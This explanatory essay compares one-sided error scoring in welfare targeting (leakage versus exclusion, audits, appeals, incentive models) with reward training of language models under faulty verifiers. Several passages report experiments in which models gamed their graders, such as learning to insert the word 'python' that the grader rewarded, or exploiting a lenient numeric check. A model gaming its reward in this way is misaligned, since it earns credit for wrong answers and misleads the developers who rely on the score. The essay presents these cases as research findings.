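# Optimizers that see only one kind of error: welfare targeting, misspecified objectives and trained AI systems

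## Two kinds of targeting error and the scores built on them

In social protection, targeting means choosing who receives a benefit. Governments target cash transfers, food aid, fee waivers and pensions, and nearly every country has at least one programme aimed at the poor, according to the World Bank book *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* (Grosh, Leite and colleagues, 2022). Giving the benefit to somebody outside the intended group is an inclusion error, or leakage, and failing to give it to somebody inside the group is an exclusion error. The same two errors occur wherever a person or a machine accepts some cases and rejects others, including in the automatic checks that developers use to train AI systems. An organisation that answers for only one of these errors has a reason to reduce it by making more of the other.

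### The two-by-two table

People are either eligible or not, and either paid or not, which gives four outcomes. The numbers below come from a worked example in the *Methodological Note on Targeting Errors Measurement* (2025), which the UN's World Food Programme (WFP) wrote for its country offices.

| | Eligible | Not eligible |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the benefit | Correct payment: 900 | Inclusion error: 350 |
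| Receives nothing | Exclusion error: 100 | Correct refusal: 350 |

The inclusion error rate is the share of recipients who are ineligible, here 350 / (900 + 350), or 28 percent. The exclusion error rate is the share of eligible people who get nothing, here 100 / (900 + 100), or 10 percent. The two rates have different denominators, so their sum is not meaningful and neither can replace the other. Kidd and Wylde (2011), in *Targeting the Poorest*, a study for the Australian aid agency, complain that authors use "inclusion error" for several different quantities, including the share of ineligible people who receive the benefit. By that definition, the inclusion error rate on WFP's numbers would be 350 / 700, or 50 percent.

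Because the two error rates have different denominators, they also require different data. An agency can estimate inclusion error by checking a sample of the people it already pays, but to estimate exclusion error it has to find people who are not on its list. WFP tells its offices that they can calculate only the inclusion error if they leave non-recipients out of a monitoring survey, and it concedes that adding them may raise the survey's cost significantly.

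Some targeting errors come from the eligibility rule rather than its implementation. Devereux, Masset and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the Targeting Effectiveness of Social Transfers*, give the example of a pension for everyone over 60. If every person over 60 receives it and nobody else does, the agency has made no implementation error. Measured against poverty, though, the scheme by design pays every well-off person over 60 and misses every poor person under 60. They advise judging a programme against its own eligibility rule before asking how well that rule tracks poverty.

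Much of this vocabulary goes back to *Two errors of targeting* (Cornia and Stewart, 1993), which distinguishes E-mistakes, where benefits reach people who are not poor, from F-mistakes, where the scheme misses some of the poor. E stands for excess coverage and F for failure, so an E-mistake is an inclusion error, not an exclusion error. The paper drew on food programmes in nine countries, from Egypt to Zambia, and concluded that universal benefits beat precisely targeted ones in most cases. This conclusion rested partly on how the two errors were weighted. Devereux and colleagues report that Cornia and Stewart suggested counting an exclusion error several times as heavily as an inclusion error, because failing to help somebody in need does more harm than wasting some money on somebody who is not.

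### Ten people and thirty dollars

Grosh and colleagues use a toy economy to show how easily these rates mislead. Ten people have incomes of $6, $8, $11, $15, $21, $25, $30, $40, $50 and $100. The poverty line is $20, so four of them are poor, and lifting all four to the line would take $40. The government has $30 and decides to target the poorest two. The book compares a scheme that pays everyone with three that pay only two people. Each cell gives the exclusion error followed by the inclusion error.

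| Who receives money | Measured against the poverty line | Measured against the poorest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Persons 1 and 2 | 50%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Persons 2 and 3 | 50%, 0% | 50%, 50% |
| Persons 3 and 4 | 50%, 0% | 100%, 100% |
| All ten | 0%, 60% | 0%, 80% |

Measured against the poverty line, all three small schemes score 50 percent exclusion error and no inclusion error, even though one does exactly what the government intended and another misses both of the people it was for. Exclusion error is 50 percent because a scheme with two places can reach at most two of the four poor people, however well officials choose. Inclusion error is zero because all the places went to poor people, but a small programme can achieve that and still miss the poorest. Measuring against the poorest fifth, which matches the size of the programme, shows the differences between the schemes.

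A single score that combines both errors does not settle the matter, because it has to give each error a weight. One family of scores in the book, borrowed from machine learning, is

F_a = (1 + a²)·C / [(1 + a²)·C + a²·M + L],

where C is the number of people correctly paid, M the number missed and L the number paid in error. A perfect scheme scores 1. With a = 1, a missed person and a wrongly paid person cost the same, and against the poorest fifth the scheme that pays persons 2 and 3 beats the universal one, 0.50 to 0.33. Setting a = 2, which the book describes as double weight on exclusion (in the formula each missed person counts four times), reverses the order: 0.50 to 0.56. Nobody's payment has changed.

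Real programmes show the same sensitivity. Brazil's Bolsa Escola paid poor families whose children aged 7 to 14 attended school. Using a 2004 household survey and the poverty line, Grosh and colleagues calculate an exclusion error of 74 percent and an inclusion error of 25 percent. But many of the households counted as excluded had no children of that age, or had incomes above the programme's limit of R$90 per person. Counting only households with children in the age range, and using the programme's limit instead of the poverty line, lowers the exclusion error to 51 percent and raises the inclusion error to 41 percent.

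### Proxy means tests and what they miss

The toy economy assumes that officials can see everyone's income. In countries where most people work informally, they cannot, and many governments predict it instead. The usual tool is the proxy means test, which originated in Chile. In Kidd and Wylde's account, analysts start with a national survey of what a sample of households consume. They run regressions to find the traits that best track consumption, usually between 10 and 30 of them, such as household size, the schooling of the household head, the type of roof, whether there is a refrigerator, and how much land the family holds. They give each trait a weight. Enumerators then visit households and record these traits, and a family qualifies if its weighted score falls below a cut-off.

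Kidd and Wylde tested such formulas on survey data from Bangladesh, Indonesia, Rwanda and Sri Lanka. The errors ranged from 44 to 55 percent when the programme covered a fifth of the population, and from 57 to 71 percent when it covered a tenth. The two error rates are equal because the study sets the eligible group equal in size to the programme, so every eligible household left out frees a place for an ineligible one. These errors are built into the formulas and arise before enumerators visit any households.

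The cause is a loose statistical fit. *Exclusion by design* (Kidd, Gelders and Bailey-Athias, 2017), a working paper for the International Labour Organization, reports that most formulas in use explain only about half of the variation in consumption between households. Mistakes in implementation add to the error. Enumerators take short-cuts, some respondents are not fully truthful, and governments often wait five years or more between surveys, so a family that loses its income in the meantime keeps its old score. Villagers in several countries told researchers that the selection looked like a lottery, which Kidd and colleagues call a reasonable assessment.

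That description goes too far if applied to the formula alone. Random selection misses a share of eligible people equal to one minus the share of the population covered. A lottery covering a fifth of the population would therefore miss about 80 percent of the poorest fifth, so a test that misses about half the people it is meant to reach does much better than chance. WFP tells its offices never to accept an error rate of 50 percent or more because that would equal random selection, but this is true only where half the population is eligible and half receives aid.

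### The dispute over poverty targeting

Simulations do not show how programmes perform once they are running. In *Hit and Miss*, Kidd and Athias (2020) used national household surveys to estimate exclusion from 42 schemes and social registries (lists governments use to select the poor) in 25 low- and middle-income countries.

| Scheme | How it selects | Exclusion error |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia, Old Age Pension | Universal for the age group | 1.5% |
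| Bolivia, Renta Dignidad pension | Universal for the age group | about 8% |
| South Africa, Child Support Grant | Means test that screens out the better-off | 13% |
| Brazil, Bolsa Família | Means test on declared income | 44% |
| Peru, Juntos | Proxy means test | 46% |
| Pakistan, Benazir Income Support | Proxy means test | 73% |
| Rwanda, VUP Direct Support | Selection by the community | 90% |

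Bolsa Família performed best of the 29 schemes and registries aimed at the poorest quarter or less. Twelve of them missed more than 70 percent of the people they were meant to reach. Across all the schemes, those with higher coverage tended to have lower exclusion error (a correlation of −0.80). Kidd and Athias conclude that a government that wants to reach the poorest should pay everyone in a broad category, such as all children or all older people.

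The gap is too large to explain away, but the comparison is biased. It ranks schemes by exclusion error alone, and because a universal pension is intended for every older person, payments to rich older people don't count as leakage. Some of the correlation is also arithmetic, since even a scheme that picked recipients by lottery would miss fewer of the people it was meant to reach as its coverage grew.

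Leite and Kanth make this point in *Measuring the Performance of Targeting Methods*, a chapter of the World Bank's book, by comparing a universal child allowance with a guaranteed minimum income for the poor. The allowance has the lower exclusion error and lifts more people over the poverty line, but it covers 5.5 times as many people and costs twice as much. The minimum income does more for those far below the line, and each unit of money spent on it closes nearly twice as much of the poverty gap, the total shortfall of the poor below that line. Leite and Kanth don't name a winner, because the choice depends on what a government values. Grosh and colleagues also object to counting errors as yes or no. In the chapter *Unpacking the Empirics of Targeting in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, they argue that such a count gives the same weight to confusing the 19th centile of the income distribution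 with the 21st as to confusing the 5th with the 60th, although the near miss is much more common and matters far less.

Neither side disputes that the errors are large. Grosh and colleagues call targeting a tool rather than an objective, say that it always brings errors and costs, and say they are not trying to persuade readers to do more or less of it. Their case for it is that a given budget reduces poverty more when it goes to the neediest. Critics such as Kidd and Athias do not take the budget as given. They hold that universal schemes attract broader public support and so last longer, and that a lack of money for them is usually a political choice. Measuring targeting errors cannot settle this disagreement, which is about taxes and politics.

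The evidence on how to select recipients is mixed. Devereux and colleagues found no best method in their review, and thought design and implementation mattered more than the choice of method. They cite an earlier survey by Coady, Grosh and Hoddinott of more than 100 programmes, in which targeting delivered on average about 25 percent more to the poor than random allocation would have, though roughly a quarter of the programmes did worse than random. In *Targeting Social Transfer Programmes*, a randomised trial in northern Kenya, selection by the community was the most accurate of three methods, which fits poorly with the Rwandan figure in the table above.

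### Objectives, proxies and training by reward

Organisations respond to the error rates they are scored on. The true objective is what a programme's designer wants, for example that the money reaches the poorest fifth and nobody else. A proxy is the measurable score that stands in for that objective. (The proxies in a proxy means test are instead household traits that stand in for income.) An optimizer is whatever adjusts behaviour to improve the score, whether an agency facing penalties or an algorithm training a model. Objective misspecification is a gap between the proxy and the true objective such that improving the proxy can worsen results on the true objective. For example, suppose an auditor in the ten-person economy scores the government only on inclusion error, measured against the poverty line. The government can cut that error from 60 percent to zero by paying only persons 3 and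 4 instead of all ten people, but the two poorest people then lose the $3 each that they had been getting.

Training a language model by reward has the same parts. A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by giving a probability to every possible next token. Developers first fit it to a very large body of text. In reward training, a form of reinforcement learning, the model then generates several answers to a task, such as a mathematics problem, and a grader scores each one. The grader may be a person, a second model fitted to people's preferences, or a verifier, which is an automatic check such as a program that compares the final number with an answer key. The training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to make higher-scoring answers more probable and lower-scoring ones less so, and repeats this over many tasks. In symbols,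 the model gives answer y to task x with probability π(y | x), the grader returns a reward r(x, y), and the algorithm adjusts π to raise the average of r. The algorithm is the optimizer and r is the proxy. The true objective, something like correct and useful answers, affects training only as far as r captures it. If a verifier passes a wrong answer (an accepted error), training makes similar answers more likely, and if it fails a correct one (a rejected correct case), training steers the model away from that answer.

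## What makes an error visible

An error is visible to an optimizer if it changes the score, penalty or training signal that the optimizer responds to. A simple test is whether the score, penalty or signal would have been different if the decision had been right. If auditors fine a welfare office for paying somebody who was not eligible, the error is visible to the office, because it would have escaped the fine had the person been eligible. If the office turns away somebody who was eligible and nobody follows it up, its score is the same as if the refusal had been right. That error is invisible to the office, even though the applicant may know about it.

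An error that is visible under one score may not be visible under another. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which spent £311 billion on benefits and state pensions in 2025-26, is judged by at least two scores. According to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), Parliament's auditor gives a yearly opinion on whether the spending conformed to the law, and DWP itself aims to cut overpayments to 2.8 percent by 2028-29.

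| Error | Estimate, 2025-26 | Counts in the audit opinion | Counts towards the 2.8% ambition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpayment through fraud | £6.8bn | Yes | Yes |
| Overpayment through a claimant's mistake | £2.0bn | Yes | Yes |
| Overpayment through an official's mistake | £1.1bn | Yes | Yes |
| Underpayment through an official's mistake | £1.2bn | Yes | No |
| Underpayment through a claimant's mistake | £3.7bn | No | No |

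The audit opinion is also a crude measure of error. The auditor has qualified it for 38 years in a row because of too much irregular spending. In most of those years, a few hundred million pounds more or less of any error would probably not have changed the opinion.

### Four ways an error can fail to count

An optimizer may fail to correct an error because nobody records it, because recording it has no consequence, because the record is noisy, or because the score gives the error too little weight.

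Exclusion errors usually go unrecorded. De Schutter (2022), the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, reports in *Non-take-up of rights in the context of social protection* that governments do not regularly collect data on how many people are eligible for each scheme and how many of them are enrolled. Estimates of the gap are rare and come mostly from rich countries.

The bottom row of the table shows an error that DWP records without consequence. DWP uses the term "unfulfilled eligibility" for cases where people already on a benefit get less than they could because they have not reported a change, such as a disability that has got worse. This affects about a tenth of the people on Personal Independence Payment, the main disability benefit. DWP used to count these sums among its headline errors, but *Fraud and error in the benefit system* has left them out since the 2023-24 figures,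 and they now appear in a separate publication. The National Audit Office still reports the total but excludes it from the audit opinion, because claimants have no legal right to the extra money until they report the change. That is a fair reading of the law, but it means that a claimant's mistake counts against DWP only when it costs the government money.

Noise is less serious than it sounds, provided it is random. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders in AI training, set out the arithmetic. Let ρ⁺ be the chance that a grader passes a wrong answer and ρ⁻ the chance that it fails a correct one. On average a correct answer then earns

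J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

more reward than a wrong one. With a perfect grader J is 1. If both kinds of mistake happen 40 percent of the time, J is 0.2, which is a weak signal but still points the right way. In one experiment they cite, researchers reversed the rewards on 40 percent of the questions, and a model's score on a mathematics test still rose from 5 to 72 percent, against 76 percent with clean rewards. Other models are more fragile, and one collapsed when researchers reversed 30 percent.

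Errors with a pattern are much worse. In another of the surveyed experiments, the grader passed any answer that contained the word "python". For those answers ρ⁺ is 1 and J is zero, so a wrong answer gets the same reward as a correct one. The model learned to use the word, and its accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 86 percent under a clean grader.

The weight given to an error matters even when the error is well recorded. DWP underpaid state pensions by an estimated £390 million in 2025-26, about a third of all its underpayments through official mistakes. But it paid out £145.8 billion in state pensions, so the National Audit Office treats the error as immaterial and leaves state pensions out of its qualified opinion. Measuring error as a percentage of spending also gives a pound underpaid the same weight as a pound overpaid, whereas Cornia and Stewart would give the underpaid pound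 several times as much. Suppose a new document check stops 300 wrongful payments and shuts out 150 eligible people. The check improves a score that weighs the two errors equally, but does net harm if an exclusion is three times as bad as a wrongful payment.

### Hidden by the decision, or missed by the check

Sometimes a decision removes the evidence that it was wrong. DWP's *Unfulfilled eligibility in the benefit system* uses a sample of benefit payments, and a refused applicant has no payment to sample. Even the £3.7 billion therefore covers only people already on a benefit, according to DWP's *Background Information and Methodology*. DWP estimates separately how many people never claim. An agency can also sample its refusals, as US food assistance does to measure wrongful denials separately, but this still misses anyone who never applied. Machine learning has the same problem, called one-sided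 feedback, when a learner receives the correct answer only for the cases it accepted.

In other cases the evidence is there but the check misses the fault. A program that fails a test has a bug, but one that passes may still have one that the test does not cover. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by comparing checks that are easy to run with the true answers. These are their results for a small language model, Qwen3-4B, before any reward training.

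| Task set | Check | Wrong answers caught | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming) | Public tests | 91% | 21% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | Public tests | 89% | 24% |
| TACO (programming) | Public tests | 88% | 65% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | Format and rule checks | 35% | 73% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | The model looks for its own mistakes | 13% | 46% |

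The tests for CodeContests and TACO catch nearly the same share of wrong answers, yet accepted answers are three times as likely to be wrong on TACO, because its problems are harder and fewer answers are correct. These tests never reject a correct program, so the figures imply that about 62 in every 1,000 TACO answers were correct. Of the 938 wrong answers, 113 passed, more than the number of correct ones. On CodeContests, about 250 in 1,000 were correct and only 65 wrong answers passed. A check that catches most wrong answers can therefore still reward mostly errors if correct answers are rare.

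More thorough record-keeping does not help here. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove this for a verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. The average reward is p_G + p_H, where p_G is the probability of a correct answer and p_H that of an accepted error, so it does not distinguish between the two. The verifier gives the same rewards in a world where every accepted answer is correct as in one where some are wrong, so training runs the same way in both and the logs have the same statistical distribution. An alarm based on the logs alone must therefore go off equally often in both worlds. The proof assumes that nobody uses other knowledge about which answers are correct. An engineer who reads the accepted programs does use such knowledge, and is in effect auditing them.

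### Why officials worry more about leakage

Auditors can sample a welfare programme's list of recipients for leakage, and journalists and politicians can find individual cases in it to point to. Brookings' *Bureaucratic solutions to problems of targeting social assistance*, a commentary on officials' incentives, argues that a few conspicuous undeserved payments can discredit a whole programme. An official who approves them may be accused of corruption, investigated or even prosecuted. The harm from failing to help a poor family, such as a child's chronic illness or later unemployment, may take years or decades to appear, and by then the official may have moved on or retired. The commentary calls it entirely rational for officials to concentrate on avoiding inclusion errors, which they do by demanding more paperwork, drawing eligibility rules tightly and doing little to publicise the benefit.

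The account is plausible, but it does not measure the motives it describes. Brookings notes that social assistance in lower-middle-income countries reaches only 54 percent of the poorest fifth, and concedes that small budgets, other policy aims and weak administration could also explain this. It does not compare countries where officials face a high risk of prosecution with countries where the risk is low, which would be the natural test.

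Exclusion produces no comparable list, largely because so many eligible people never apply. De Schutter separates those who never claim from those who claim and get nothing. Only the second group leaves a file in an office. For most of the benefits that researchers have examined in the European Union, the two groups together make up more than 40 percent of eligible people. In the United States, an estimated 72 percent of eligible families do not receive the main cash benefit for poor families, up from 31 percent in 1997. *Social exclusion and access to social protection schemes* (Kidd, 2014) reports that 51 percent of eligible households in Mexican cities did not register for the Progresa cash transfer. About half of these had not heard of it, and 28 percent did not know where to sign up.

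Governments sometimes do have a list of the people they exclude. Pakistan surveyed households across the country for its Benazir Income Support Programme and identified 7.5 million eligible families, but Kidd reports that 2 million of them never enrolled because they lacked a computerised identity card. A missing list therefore cannot be the whole explanation for their exclusion.

### Oversight by complaint

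If officials refuse too many applicants because auditors check payments, they should approve too many where oversight starts from complaints by refused applicants. *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) analyses this second case. In its model, an official decides whether an applicant gets a benefit, using information that is correct with probability q > 1/2. Applicants want the benefit whether or not they qualify, so those wrongly refused complain and those wrongly paid do not. A superior can investigate any case, at a cost, and penalises the official for a mistake.

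Consider an official whose information points to refusal. An honest refusal is wrong with probability 1 − q, and the applicant then complains. Granting the benefit anyway is wrong with probability q, but nobody complains, and the superior finds out only by checking approvals. The official will refuse honestly only if

(1 − q) · r_c ≤ q · r_a,

where r_c is the chance that the superior investigates a complaint and r_a the chance that the superior investigates an approval. Complaints in the model always signal a real mistake, so the superior would like to look into all of them and into relatively few approvals. When the cost of investigation rises with the square of its probability, the ideal rates are r_c = 1 and r_a = 1 − q. With q = 0.8, the official's risk is then 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 for an honest refusal and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for giving in. Giving in is safer, and this is so for every q below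 1.

In the model, a superior who anticipates that officials will be tempted to grant too much will ignore some valid complaints and check more approvals than would otherwise be worthwhile. With q = 0.8, the best policy is to respond to about 95 percent of complaints instead of all of them, and to check 24 percent of approvals instead of 20. Officials then refuse honestly, but the superior corrects fewer mistaken refusals, and the share of applicants who end up with the benefit falls from 58 to 57 percent.

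Los Angeles offers some evidence for the temptation. In 1998, after a corruption scandal, the city's police department began to investigate every complaint against an officer. The Becker Friedman Institute, summarising a later paper by Prendergast, reports that the ratio of arrests to crimes fell by 40 percent between 1998 and 2002. The fall was smaller, 29 percent, for crimes with victims, who can complain when the police do nothing. Late in 2002 the department let commanders dismiss frivolous complaints, and by 2006 the ratio was back at its 1998 level. The ratio for the county sheriff's department, which polices neighbouring areas, hardly changed. The reversal and the comparison make a general trend an unlikely explanation. The figures do not separate arrests that officers should have made from bad arrests that the new rules prevented, although Prendergast infers some real harm from a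 rise in homicides that did not occur in the sheriff's area.

The direction of the bias therefore depends on which mistakes are noticed by someone who can punish them. Prendergast limits the model to cases where those who lose from a wrongful grant do not know about it or are too disorganised to object. Taxpayers usually fit that description. But where an auditor samples payments on their behalf, officials face penalties for wrongful grants too, which can shift the bias back towards refusal.

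### How far appeals reveal exclusion

The complaint model assumes that applicants know when an official has wronged them and can easily complain. This is seldom true of poor people who are refused a cash transfer. Kidd found that some schemes had no appeals process at all, including the conditional cash transfers of Brazil, Chile and Costa Rica in the mid-2000s. Kenya designed an appeals process for its programme for orphans and vulnerable children but left it inactive because inaccurate targeting had excluded so many people. High exclusion can be a reason not to allow appeals, so a low number of appeals is poor evidence that exclusion is low.

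Where appeals exist, the permitted grounds may exclude the main source of error. The Philippines selects families for its Pantawid Pamilya programme with a proxy means test. A rejected family can ask for a new survey, which will help if an enumerator recorded something wrong. Kidd notes that about 15 percent of the entries on such scorecards in Indonesia were inaccurate. But if a family's details were recorded correctly and the formula misclassified it, a new survey will probably give the same result, and the programme does not allow appeals against the formula. Appeals are also difficult when communities select recipients, because they usually keep no record of their reasons, and in northern Kenya neighbours may pressure excluded people not to appeal.

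Appeals can work better, as they do in South Africa, where social grants use an income test that applicants can understand. A refused applicant can ask the agency to reconsider, then go to an independent tribunal, and finally seek judicial review. Even so, Kidd cites a study by UNICEF and the agency in which the Child Support Grant missed 23.7 percent of eligible children, well above the 13 percent that Kidd and Athias estimated. Some of the missed families had never applied because they believed that only mothers could claim, so they had no refusal to appeal.

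## Why leaving out one error distorts the result

A welfare office that answers only for leakage will tend to exclude more eligible people than its designers would want, provided that four things are true:

1. Wrongful inclusions and wrongful exclusions both do harm.
2. The office's score counts only the inclusions.
3. The office can reduce inclusions by accepting more exclusions.
4. The office acts on its score.

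The argument applies to any optimizer, and it also works in reverse, for a score that counts only exclusions. But each of the four premises can fail. For example, many programmes have a fixed number of places, so the office cannot reduce one error by accepting more of the other, and the conclusion does not hold.

### Where to set the bar

Suppose an official thinks that an applicant is eligible with probability p. Let a wrongful inclusion cost a and a wrongful exclusion cost b, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Accepting the applicant is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so it costs (1 − p)a on average. Refusing is a mistake with probability p and costs pb on average. Accepting is better when (1 − p)a < pb, which rearranges to

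p > a / (a + b).

The bar is 1/2 if the two errors are equally bad. It falls to 1/4 if an exclusion is three times as bad as an inclusion, so the official should accept many people who are probably not eligible. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the rule for two errors of any severity and gives an opposite example, in which a bank can be right to decline a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, prove the same rule for calibrated probabilities, where, for example, about 30 percent of the applicants rated at 0.3 are eligible.

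If the score leaves out exclusions, b = 0 and the bar becomes a/a, which is 1. The office then does best by refusing everyone whose eligibility is in any doubt. If the score leaves out inclusions instead, the bar falls to 0 and the office does best by accepting everyone. Elkan treats both as cases of a badly formed set of costs, in which a wrong decision costs no more than a right one and the best policy ignores the evidence about the applicant.

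Lenders aren't fined for turning away good customers, but they still lend because they earn money on good loans. In an example that Elkan discusses, a bank gains 1 when a customer repays and loses 5 when a customer defaults, so it should lend when the probability of repayment exceeds 5/6. Crediting correct acceptances leads to the same decisions as penalising wrongful refusals, because the bank loses a potential profit whenever it refuses a good customer. A welfare office scored on its number of wrongful payments gets no such credit for paying the right person.

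### A thousand applicants

In this example, there are five groups of 200 applicants, whose members are eligible with probabilities 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the 1,000 applicants, 500 are eligible. The office can tell the groups apart but not the people within a group, and it accepts the groups with the highest probabilities first. With a = 1 and b = 3, the counted loss is the number of people wrongly included, and the true loss adds three for every person wrongly excluded.

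| Groups accepted | Wrongly included | Wrongly excluded | Leakage rate | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 500 | – | 1,500 |
| 1 | 20 | 320 | 10% | 980 |
| 2 | 80 | 180 | 20% | 620 |
| 3 | 180 | 80 | 30% | 420 |
| 4 | 320 | 20 | 40% | 380 |
| All 5 | 500 | 0 | 50% | 500 |

The bar is 0.25, so the office should accept four groups, which the table shows has the lowest true loss, 380. Most people in the fourth group are ineligible. Refusing the group would prevent 140 wrongful payments but exclude 60 eligible people, which would add 180 to the true loss. An office judged only on wrongful payments would choose the top row, where the counted loss is zero but the true loss is 1,500.

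No real agency would run a programme that pays nobody, because politicians would notice. A cap on the leakage rate is more realistic. With a cap of 10 percent, the office can admit only the first group, and it excludes 320 of the 500 eligible people. A cap of 40 percent would have led to the best result, but to choose it, the designer would need to know how many eligible people each stricter cap would exclude, and a leakage score doesn't measure that.

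Reducing leakage helps up to a point. If the office starts by accepting everyone, dropping the least likely group reduces the true loss from 500 to 380. Dropping the next group raises the true loss, and each group after that raises it by more. Early success in cutting leakage is therefore weak evidence that cutting it further will help.

### How well the premises hold

Wrongful exclusion nearly always does some harm, though less when the person is close to the poverty line. Grosh and colleagues point out that some exclusion is usually acceptable under a welfare measure that gives more weight to poorer people, because the programme may do more good by paying larger sums to the very poor people it reaches.

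Sometimes the programme with less leakage is clearly better. Grosh and colleagues use a household survey to compare two programmes. Programme A misses 55.7 percent of the extremely poor, and 88.7 percent of its recipients are not extremely poor. For programme B, the figures are 63.7 and 49.9 percent. For every 100 extremely poor people, A reaches 44 and also pays about 348 others, while B reaches 36 and also pays about 36 others. A therefore reaches eight more extremely poor people than B but wrongly pays 312 more others, so it is better only if missing an extremely poor person is more than about 39 times as bad as paying someone who is not extremely poor. This calculation treats everyone above the line alike, though some of A's other recipients may be nearly as poor as the people it is for. Even so, a government that counted both errors could easily choose B.

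Few scores leave out exclusion altogether. More often they count only part of it or give it too little weight. The error rate in US food assistance, for example, includes underpayments to enrolled households but not wrongful refusals. Giving exclusion too little weight distorts decisions in the same direction as leaving it out, but less. If the score in the example gave exclusions a weight of 1 instead of 3, the bar would be 0.5. The office would then be indifferent about the third group, and the true loss would be 420 or 620, depending on what it did with them.

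The office can trade one error for the other only if it is unsure who is eligible. With perfect information it could stop all leakage without excluding anyone eligible, and better information generally lets it reduce both errors at once. *A poor means test?* (Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle, 2018) assessed proxy means tests with data from nine African countries. The standard formulas helped to filter out people who were not poor but excluded many who were, and formulas designed with a focus on the poor generally did better. So some exclusion results from a badly designed formula and is not an unavoidable effect of keeping leakage low. But better information takes money and staff time, while a stricter cutoff costs the office nothing. If its score ignores exclusion, the office has little reason to pay for better information.

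Training algorithms act on their scores more reliably than people do. In one experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), the verifier passed correct numerical answers but also wrong ones within a certain distance on one side of the correct answer. By the end of training, it was passing nearly all of the model's wrong answers. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) mentions a teacher in South Carolina who gave pupils answers to a statewide test to get a better performance rating, but many teachers and welfare officials care about the people they serve and would not do this.

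Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, represent a partial response with a number λ between 0 and 1. The agent gives weight λ to its score and 1 − λ to what the designer really wants. For an office whose score ignores exclusions, this puts the bar at

a / (a + (1 − λ)b).

In the example, λ = 0.2 gives a bar of 0.29, and the office still accepts four groups. It accepts three when λ = 0.5 raises the bar to 0.40, and only one when λ = 0.9 raises it to 0.77. Conscientious staff can therefore make the same decisions under mild pressure, but under strong pressure they behave almost as if they did not care about exclusion.

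### When the number of places is fixed

So far the office has been free to decide how many people to accept. Suppose instead that it has K places and must fill them all. If I of them go to ineligible people, K − I go to eligible people. With E eligible people in total, the number excluded is

E − (K − I) = E − K + I.

With 400 places and 500 eligible applicants, the number of wrongful exclusions is always 100 more than the number of wrongful inclusions, I. If the office fills the places by lottery, about 200 go to ineligible people and 300 eligible people miss out. If it takes the two groups most likely to be eligible, those numbers fall to 80 and 180. Each wrongful inclusion the office avoids also prevents a wrongful exclusion. The true loss is b(E − K) + (a + b)I, which rises and falls with I whatever the values of a and b. A score that counts only leakage therefore ranks the office's options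 correctly. When the number of places equals the number of eligible people, as in Kidd and Wylde's simulations, the two error counts are equal.

Flores and colleagues make the same distinction in machine learning. They separate independent decisions, where the relative harm of the two errors sets the threshold for accepting a case, from "top-K" decisions, such as allocating intensive-care beds, where only a fixed number of cases can be accepted. In top-K decisions, models rank in the same order whether they are compared by the share of accepted cases that are correct or by the share of deserving cases that are accepted. For a welfare programme, the first share is one minus the inclusion error rate, and the second is one minus the exclusion error rate.

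Many programmes in poor countries are close to this situation. Grosh and colleagues report that 34 percent of people in Ethiopia were poor and social assistance covered 8 percent of the population. In Tanzania, the figures were 47 and 13 percent. Sierra Leone had more than ten times as many poor people as social assistance served. In such places, a payment to somebody who is not poor uses money that could have gone to a poor person, so reducing leakage is a way to reduce exclusion. But most exclusion would remain, because E − K is large and only a bigger budget can reduce it.

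The exception holds only if the office fills the places it frees. If the office can leave them empty, return unspent money to the treasury or pay fewer people more, the acceptance rate can vary again and the trade-off between the two errors returns. Grosh and colleagues describe a second case, in which the budget is large enough for all the poor. Removing an ineligible recipient may then save money, but it does not bring in an eligible person, because eligible people were not being left out for lack of money. Even with fixed places, a count of errors does not show which eligible people miss out, as in the ten-person economy.

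### Effort on what the employer can measure

The threshold rule takes the office's information as given. But a one-sided score also affects how officials divide their time between tasks such as checking documents and finding eligible people who have not applied. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's standard analysis, an agent divides effort among several tasks. The employer benefits from all of them but has noisy measures of only some, and pays a fixed sum plus an amount proportional to measured performance. The agent dislikes risk and finds each extra unit of effort harder than the last.

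Their leading example is teaching. Test scores measure basic skills, and nothing measures curiosity or clear thinking. Leaving risk aside, the best reward for an extra unit of measured performance is

α = B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂ / C₂₂.

B₁ is the value to the employer of an extra unit of effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured skills. C₂₂ is how fast the cost of an extra unit of effort on the unmeasured skills rises as the teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ is how fast that cost rises as the teacher works harder on basic skills. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured teaching the teacher gives up for each extra unit of measured teaching. The reward α should therefore equal the value of an extra unit of measured teaching minus the value of the unmeasured teaching it displaces. If both kinds are worth 1 per unit and each unit of measured teaching displaces 0.6 units of unmeasured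 teaching, α is 0.4. If unmeasured teaching is worth 2 per unit instead, α is −0.2, and the school would do better to discourage work on test scores.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also show when the employer should offer no bonus at all. A building contractor, for example, can divide attention between finishing on time, which the owner can measure, and careful work, which the owner cannot. They assume that the contractor finds an hour of either kind of work equally burdensome, will willingly work up to some limit for a fixed fee, and produces a worthless job without any careful work. Under a fixed fee, the contractor is happy to divide the time as the owner asks. Even a small bonus for punctuality leads the contractor to put all the attention into speed, which makes the job worthless. A fixed fee is therefore best, even if the contractor does not mind risk.

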